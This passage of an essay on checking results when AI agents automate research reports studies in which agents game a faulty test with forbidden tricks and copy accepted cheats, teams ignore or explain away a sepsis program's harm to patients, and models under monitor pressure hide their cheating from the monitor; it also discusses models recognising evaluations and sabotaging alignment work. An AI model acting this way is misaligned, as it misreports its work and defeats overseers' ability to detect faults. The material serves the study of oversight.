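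### Teams in which nobody tests the whole

An agent that can check a premise may still not check it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming jobs to single agents and to teams of nine. In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested each program on another 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis.

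The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In each team, a manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder. All nine agents used the same Claude model.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview built programs whose detection rate was about 59 percentage points below that of a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 or less for two other models. To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, noticed that the program would harm patients, and tried to fix it.

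These three behaviours account for 84% of the average gap. More than half of the gap disappears only when the analysis includes attempts to fix the problem (own calculation), which suggests that noticing the harm was often not enough. Agents explained the problem away, left it to others or ignored it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd often fail to help.

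The explanation worked less well for a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. There the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic, and neither job was a research project.

Having agents review each other's parts did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the whole system's safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

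A series of papers by different agents resembles the team more than the single agent. Each agent is responsible for one new step, and a premise that looks doubtful came from another agent. In Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' model of how errors die out, this would reduce both p, the chance that someone checks the results behind a new one, and the chance that an error, once found, is corrected.

Missed checks are not independent. Suppose each of nine agents has a 30% chance of testing the assembled program. The chance that none of them tests it is 4% if they decide independently, but 70% if they are copies of one model and all make the same decision (own calculation; the 30% rate is invented).

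### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent's error can also make another agent's error more likely even when neither agent builds on the other's result. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing special code for the test's inputs, and directed agents that could not finish the task to stop and explain why. An agent counted as cheating if it used such a trick to pass the faulty test.

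When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code, so a map of code reuse would have shown no links between their programs.

A shared instruction could have a similar effect without contact between agents. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. If the standard instructions for thousands of research agents included a sentence like this, many of their results could contain the same kind of error.

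Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% where they posted warnings.

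Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from imitating it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents who saw them went on to cheat. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96%. These agents often reused a condemned method, whereas Ben-Eliezer and colleagues assume that nobody builds on a condemned result.

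A simple chain shows how far this departs from independent errors. Suppose that each agent sees only the previous agent's work, that the automatic test accepts every cheat, and that agents cheat 94% of the time after a cheat and 4% of the time after honest work. In the long run, 40% of the agents cheat, in runs of about 17. Setting ε to 4%, the rate after honest work, would underestimate the number of bad results tenfold. With the rates from the unlabelled networks, 44% and 2%, only about 3.4% cheat, in runs of about two. (These are own calculations. The network rates come from agents with six neighbours, so applying them to a single line is rough.)

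Errors that a checker accepts spread more easily than errors it rejects, so the most common errors in a field could become the ones its checkers can't detect. This would raise s, the share of errors in a shared blind spot, and make even a large number of AI reviewers less useful.

The effect may not generalize. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

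Similar behaviour has appeared in agents doing research. Vaid cites a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which some agents in a research swarm (a large group of cooperating agents) reported a cheat to the rest but could not stop it from spreading.

### An alignment chain of five steps

Imagine that agents at an AI company carry out the following project:

1. They build a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and is meant to detect deception.
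2. With the probe, they find that a certain kind of training makes models more deceptive.
3. They design a new training method that avoids the problem.
4. They train a new model this way, and a safety evaluation that uses the probe finds the model honest.
5. The company puts the new model to work on the next round of research, starting with a better probe.

Every step has a quick test, but each could also be wrong in a way that its test would miss.

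| Step | Quick test | Error that could go unnoticed for long |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Try it on models deliberately trained to lie | It misses deception that nobody has staged |
| Finding | Rerun the code and repeat the experiment on other models | The probe reacts to something else, such as a style of writing |
| Training method | See whether the probe gives fewer warnings | The model still deceives people but no longer sets off the probe |
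| Safety evaluation | Run it again with new questions | The model recognises the test and behaves well during it |
| Next model | Score it on research tasks | On rare occasions it produces misleading research |

Quick tests mostly confirm that a step worked, assuming the earlier steps were sound. If a second team repeated a finding on ten other models using the same probe, all ten results would still depend on that probe being valid. A drug trial that relies on an unchecked blood test has the same problem.

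The error in the third row has a real precedent. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to detect cheating by reading models' written reasoning. When they also rewarded models for satisfying the monitor, models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Anyone who looked only at the monitor's results would have concluded that the training had worked.

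A faulty probe would do the most damage because both the training method and the evaluation rely on it. Suppose the probe has a 5% chance of being faulty, and that a fault makes the training method fail and the evaluation miss the failure. Suppose also that when the probe is sound, the method still fails 20% of the time and the evaluation catches 90% of those failures. The chance that training produces an unsafe model and the evaluation passes it is then 6.9%. It would fall to 3.5% if the evaluation used a second probe with the same 5% risk but unrelated faults.

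The gap widens as agents improve. If they made no mistakes other than faulty probes, the chance would still be 5% with one probe, but only 0.25% with two. Reducing errors elsewhere in the chain cannot bring the risk below the risk that the shared probe is faulty. (These are own calculations with invented rates.)

The fifth step restarts the chain, because the new model helps build and check the next probe. If the first round missed a flaw in the new model, that model may pass the flaw on to its successor or fail to detect it there. The new model could also do useful work for months without showing the flaw.

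### The case for and against delegating alignment research

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about delegating this research to AI agents. He separates empirical alignment research, which experiments can test, from conceptual research, which people have to judge mainly by thinking it through. Agents could start with the empirical work, and its results could then help people evaluate the conceptual work. People can also judge an agent by how it works and what it seems to be aiming at, as well as by its output.

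This order makes sense because it starts with the work that is easiest to check, but it makes the least checkable work depend on tools that agents have built. If the probe in the example is one of these tools, a quick test on staged lies would not justify trusting it with arguments that people cannot assess themselves. Judging how an agent works has the same weakness when the method comes from earlier agents' research.

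Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, because missed errors may surface only after deployment. Anthropic shares part of this concern. According to the technology news site The Decoder, *When AI builds itself* describes human code review as a bottleneck and warns of rare misalignment compounding across models that build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

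*Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments. Sabotage would make ε nearly useless as a guide, because an agent could place a few errors where they matter most and where checkers are least likely to look. Brandenberger and colleagues proved that checks can remove planted errors, but their proof requires that the adversary act rarely. That condition may not hold if copies of one model do most of the research.

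Supporters of delegation can point to successes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 improved a stronger model's alignment score. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

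Both results come from tasks where success can be measured quickly. The alignment score corresponds to the third row of the table, where a training method can improve the measurement without fixing the problem. An agent could also become much better at choosing promising experiments without becoming better at getting true results from them.

Refusing to delegate also carries a risk, because if companies keep using agents to make models more capable while people do the alignment research by hand, each new model could come with less evidence about its safety. Human researchers also build on one another's unchecked results, though more slowly. Delegation is easiest to defend for steps such as rerunning experiments or searching for better training methods, provided that people have tested the measuring tools separately. It is hardest to defend for the tools themselves and for the final judgement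 that a model is safe, because evidence against either may take months to appear. Waiting between model generations, as some have proposed, would allow some of that evidence to appear before the next model starts work.

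## Where to spend limited checking

With AI agents, the imagined field can check 1,600 of its 10,000 results a year. It can get more out of those checks by choosing results according to their place in the dependency graph instead of picking them at random. (The calculations on spacing and placement are own work. They assume, as before, that each new step is wrong with probability 5% and that a false premise always ruins whatever rests on it.)

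### Spacing checks along a chain

Checkers who pick 16% of results at random leave some long gaps by chance. The probability that the 20 results before a new one are all unchecked is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. In the imagined field, about 300 new results a year would follow such a gap.

Checking every sixth or seventh result in each chain takes the same number of checks and never leaves more than six unchecked results in a row. If each new result is counted before its own check, the mean depth falls from 6.25 to 3.6, and the share of new results that are false falls from 25% to 17%.

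Evenly spaced checks work only if each one tests all the results since the last check at once, as repeating the drug trial with a different way of measuring the protein would. If checking means reading every step since the last check, the checks add up to reading all 10,000 results, which the field doesn't have the capacity to do.

Spacing also does nothing to shorten the verification lag, which accounts for most of the depth when agents build quickly.

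Spacing checks is harder when each result has several premises. A simple rule is to label each result with its unverified depth, which is one more than the highest depth among its premises, and to check it as soon as that number reaches a limit. Let v be the share of results checked under this rule, m the number of premises per result, and x the share of results with a depth of at most d. If authors pick premises at random from earlier work, all m premises have a depth of at most d with probability xᵐ, so the share of results with a depth of at most d + 1 is v + xᵐ. That share climbs to 1 as d increases only if v is greater than the largest value of x − xᵐ. Otherwise the field has too few checks to enforce any limit.

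The table compares the verified shares needed to stop unchecked chains from growing indefinitely.

| Premises per result | Random checks | Checks at a depth limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any above 0 | any above 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The rule needs far fewer checks than random selection, but the imagined field's 0.16 is too low even when each result has only two premises. With three premises per result, keeping to a limit of seven would require checking 44% of results.

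### Checking what other results rest on

Suppose the drug research has grown to ten results, and somebody has confirmed only the dye. Here a check covers only the result's own step, and the authors correct any error it reveals. The last column shows how much checking that result alone reduces the expected number of false results.

| Result | Premises | Other results that rest on it | Fall in false results |
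|---|---|---|---|
| Dye | none | 9 | already checked |
| Blood test | dye | 8 | 0.41 |
| Drug trial | blood test | 4 | 0.22 |
| Population survey | blood test | 3 | 0.17 |
| Dose model | trial | 2 | 0.12 |
| Dosing schedule | dose model | 1 | 0.08 |
| Risk score | survey | 1 | 0.08 |
| Screening guideline | survey | 0 | 0.05 |
| Side-effect study | trial | 0 | 0.05 |
| Treatment plan (newest) | dosing schedule, risk score | 0 | 0.04 |

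Without further checks, an average of 1.30 of the results are false. Checking the treatment plan lowers this to 1.27, while checking the blood test lowers it to 0.90, a reduction eleven times as large.

A doctor who cares only about the treatment plan benefits equally from checking any of the seven unchecked steps behind it (counting the plan's own). Checking any one of them lowers the plan's chance of being false from 30% to 26%. Most of the benefit of checking the blood test goes to people working on other branches, so whoever wrote the plan has little reason to choose it over another step.

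The blood test is also the oldest of the nine, so its users may already have found its faults. But checking it is still more worthwhile than checking the treatment plan, unless its error rate is about 0.5% (a tenth of the others') or lower.

Choosing the right result to check requires knowing the whole dependency graph. The blood test, the trial and the survey each have exactly two direct users, so counting direct users doesn't distinguish them, and citation counts would be an even worse guide.

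Some experiments support choosing checks deliberately. *JOVE* (2026) describes a system that splits a question into steps for language models and verifies the steps where a check would reveal the most for the resources it uses. On a set of multi-step questions, it was 7.0 percentage points more accurate than the best random checking on the same budget. But even when all five verified steps passed, the final answer was right only 87.3% of the time.

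*Sherlock* (2025) recommends checking an AI agent's workflow in a different order: the final steps first, then the initial ones, then those with the most inputs. This makes sense when only the final output matters. In the drug research, following this order would mean starting with the guideline, the side-effect study and the treatment plan, which are the three least useful checks for the field as a whole. The order would be more useful if patients were about to receive the treatment.

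Checkers can also look for signs that a result is unusually likely to be wrong. In Mohasel Arjomandi's biomedical data, journals later retracted 0.035% of papers that cited no retracted work, 0.27% of those that cited one retracted paper, and 0.51% of those that cited two. Papers that cited retracted work made up 2% of the total but 16% of the later retractions (own calculation). They are therefore a good place to start, although checking only them would miss 84% of the later retractions.

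Such clues matter because the number of random checks needed grows with output. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document with an even chance of containing two false claims. To be 80% confident that a document that passes has no false claims, a checker has to examine 5 claims if it contains 10, or 40 if it contains 80. If the checker knew that any false claims in the longer document would be among 20 particular ones, checking 10 of those would be enough (own calculation).

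### Maps, gates and shared records

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that each research project keep a map of its questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. The map shows how these depend on one another, whether a person or an AI system proposed each one, and who has checked it. At certain points, called *decision gates*, the project can continue only if someone has checked everything the next stage depends on or an accountable person has explicitly accepted the remaining verification debt.

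In the drug research, a gate could require somebody to test the dose model before the first patient starts the dosing schedule. Researchers could still explore other models in the meantime. Gates put checks where an error would have serious consequences, instead of at regular intervals.

The same rule lets a project leader in a hurry accept the debt at every gate. Celik and Al-Hashimi also warn that keeping the map takes time, that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look strong, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. They suggest that AI agents draft the map and people correct it. Nobody has yet tested whether projects with such maps catch more errors, and Celik and Al-Hashimi call for studies of this.

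Ma proposes a similar record, called a *blueprint*, to accompany each paper. Software can flag some faults in it, such as a claim marked as supported with nothing linked to support it. But authors can hide the difficult part of an argument inside one large entry, and a dishonest author can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Journals might also require blueprints even if they don't save reviewers any time. Earlier schemes like this stalled because authors did the extra work and got nothing for it. Ma expects AI agents to take over much of that work. He has not yet tested whether blueprints make checking faster.

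Zong and Zhang want to collect the checks that researchers already make when they read, teach or reuse a paper. Their *community verification layer*, proposed in October 2026, would attach each check to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper and record how deep the check went. Contributors would give their judgement before seeing anyone else's, because experiments in other areas show that people copy visible opinions.

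The layer would also suggest what to check next. Its priority score is the product of six factors divided by the expected cost of the check. The factors are the checker's competence and independence, how uncertain and how neglected the claim is, the consequences if it is wrong, and how much the check would add. A replication of the blood test could cost eleven times as much as a check of the treatment plan and still rank about level with it, if the two claims scored alike on everything else (own calculation).

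Uncertainty is the weak point in this score. If the layer estimated it from expressed doubts, it would have given the quantum Stein's lemma a low priority for most of the twelve years before anyone noticed the gap. Reserving some checks for heavily used results that nobody doubts would reduce this problem. Zong and Zhang, who report no pilot, also worry that people could flood the layer with low-value papers and that even the label "unverified" might lend such papers some legitimacy.

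*Plato's Cave*, by Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, does test a tool of this kind. The program uses a language model to turn a paper into a graph of up to 16 claims, methods and pieces of evidence. AI agents search the web to rate each item, and the program then lowers the rating of anything that depends on a poorly rated item. In a pilot with 104 papers, its scores ranked a good paper above a bad one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

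That figure probably overstates the program's performance, because the team tuned its settings on the same papers. The "good" and "bad" labels were rough overall judgements, and the team didn't compare the program with any other method. Scoring a paper costs only about $0.15 and takes about 65 minutes. At the pilot's pace, scoring the 8,400 results that the imagined field leaves unchecked each year would take about 47 days and cost roughly $1,300 (own calculation). Such scores could help people choose what to check, but they are far too unreliable to count as checks. Each graph also covers only one paper, so it can't show where one paper relies on another.

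### Recalling everything that depends on a failed result

A map is also useful after a check fails. Suppose a checker traces the treatment plan back through the dosing schedule and finds that the blood test is faulty. In Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' model, the checker removes only the five results on the path they followed. The survey, the guideline, the risk score and the side-effect study stay in circulation, even though they depend on the same faulty test. With a complete map, the checker could recall all nine results at once.

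Recalling every claim that depends on a failed premise can go too far, because some of those claims have other support. *AutoResearch* (2026) tested this approach and several others on 815 events. It caught all the affected claims, but it also flagged 30.3% of the claims that still had another sufficient line of support. A system that recorded which combinations of premises were enough to support each claim made no mistakes. Without those combinations, it found only 20.5% of the claims it should have withdrawn.

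These tests used complete records. When some dependencies were missing from the records, the share of errors that escaped matched the share of missing dependencies, and the system's log showed no problem. The gaps compound along a chain, so if authors leave out one dependency in ten, a recall reaches a result ten steps below the failed premise only 35% of the time (own calculation).

Celik and Al-Hashimi avoid some of the harm of false alarms by sending dependent claims back for review instead of declaring them false. Review would have suited the results that relied on Stein's lemma, since some of them survived. *EULER* (2026) describes a more selective system for mathematical research by AI agents. It withdraws only the conclusions that used the failed step, and keeps the old record when someone later repairs the step.

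Existing literature rarely comes with such records. Gracia confirmed 24 citations of papers that journals had already retracted. None of the citations mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results. In one large collection of papers for training AI, only 3 of the 3,001 papers checked still had a reference list, so the collection would give a model trained on it little information about how papers depend on one another.

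Agents can reconstruct missing links by reading, but this takes time. In a *GitSwarm* (2026) experiment, four agents dealt with a retracted result that several branches depended on, and each agent could read only a quarter of the archive. Recorded dependencies let them follow the affected branches without working out every link from the text.

### Holding output to checking capacity

A field can also raise its verified share by producing less. *NOVA* (2026) considers a system that verifies everything it generates on a fixed budget. Its output can't exceed the budget divided by the cost of generating and verifying one candidate, so when verification is much more expensive than generation, verification limits the rate of discovery.

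To get back to a verified share of 0.8 with 1,600 checks, the imagined field would have to cut its output from 10,000 results to 2,000. At an error rate of 5% per step and with random checks, the cut would prevent about 2,350 false results a year but also lose about 5,650 true ones (own calculation). The field would lose fewer true results if researchers could identify and drop their weakest results. *NOVA* makes the related point that, for systems that verify only some of their candidates, the best balance between generating and verifying depends on how well they can rank candidates beforehand.

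A less restrictive limit would let agents generate any number of results but require them to treat unchecked ones as hypotheses and build on them only provisionally. Enforcing this would need the same dependency records as a recall.

Some limits on submission already exist. Ma describes how arXiv's computer science section began in October 2025 to accept survey articles only after successful peer review, because AI had made them so quick to write. This keeps readers from being overwhelmed by surveys, but it leaves the checking to journals and conferences. It also affects few of the results that others build on, since surveys mostly summarise earlier work.

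Quotas and fees are easy to game. An author with a quota of two papers a year can add friends as lead authors or pack ten results into one paper, which is then harder to check. In Achim's model, a fee discourages imitation only if it rises with a paper's scope, and any substantial fee would fall hardest on researchers with little funding.

### Waiting between model generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the suggested wait as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could extend substantially.

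The wait lengthens the generation time τ of a dependency chain. Suppose testing takes twelve months to show whether a model has a hidden flaw, and each new model helps build the next one after two months. The chain is then six generations deep before the first test is complete. A 90-day wait raises τ to about five months and lowers the depth to three.

This works only if testing continues during the wait. If evaluators worked only in the two months between waits, the twelve months of testing would take 30 calendar months, and the depth would be 30/5, or six again. (These are my own calculations with invented times.) Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), sets the same condition. It argues for slowing down so that risk prevention can keep up, and adds that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

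Anthropic has begun to try this itself. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a frontier-advancing model to research how to make future models more capable. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Two weeks is enough to run the quick tests in the five-step alignment project, but not to find the errors those tests miss.

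Most research would also continue during a waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that a company can keep using its best deployed model, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. At one result a week, the older model could extend a chain by nine to thirteen results in 60 to 90 days. Those results would at least come from a model that people had tested for longer.

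Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could avoid it by upgrading its models in small steps.

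Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too weak or too strict. Lifland supports the wait but thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Even a short delay has drawbacks. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he recalls in the September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

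David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. He reasoned that large companies with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

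The criticism applies more strongly to the audits and resident evaluators in Amodei's plan than to the wait. The wait would take time rather than a fixed sum of money, and would apply only to much stronger frontier models. A law with a vague definition of "frontier" could still catch smaller companies. Exempting them also has a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

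According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks had argued in September that the companies could slow down on their own, and that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI. Liability would give companies a reason to check their premises before relying on them. But a court can award damages only after harm has occurred, and the injured party may have to trace the harm through a long chain of results that nobody recorded.
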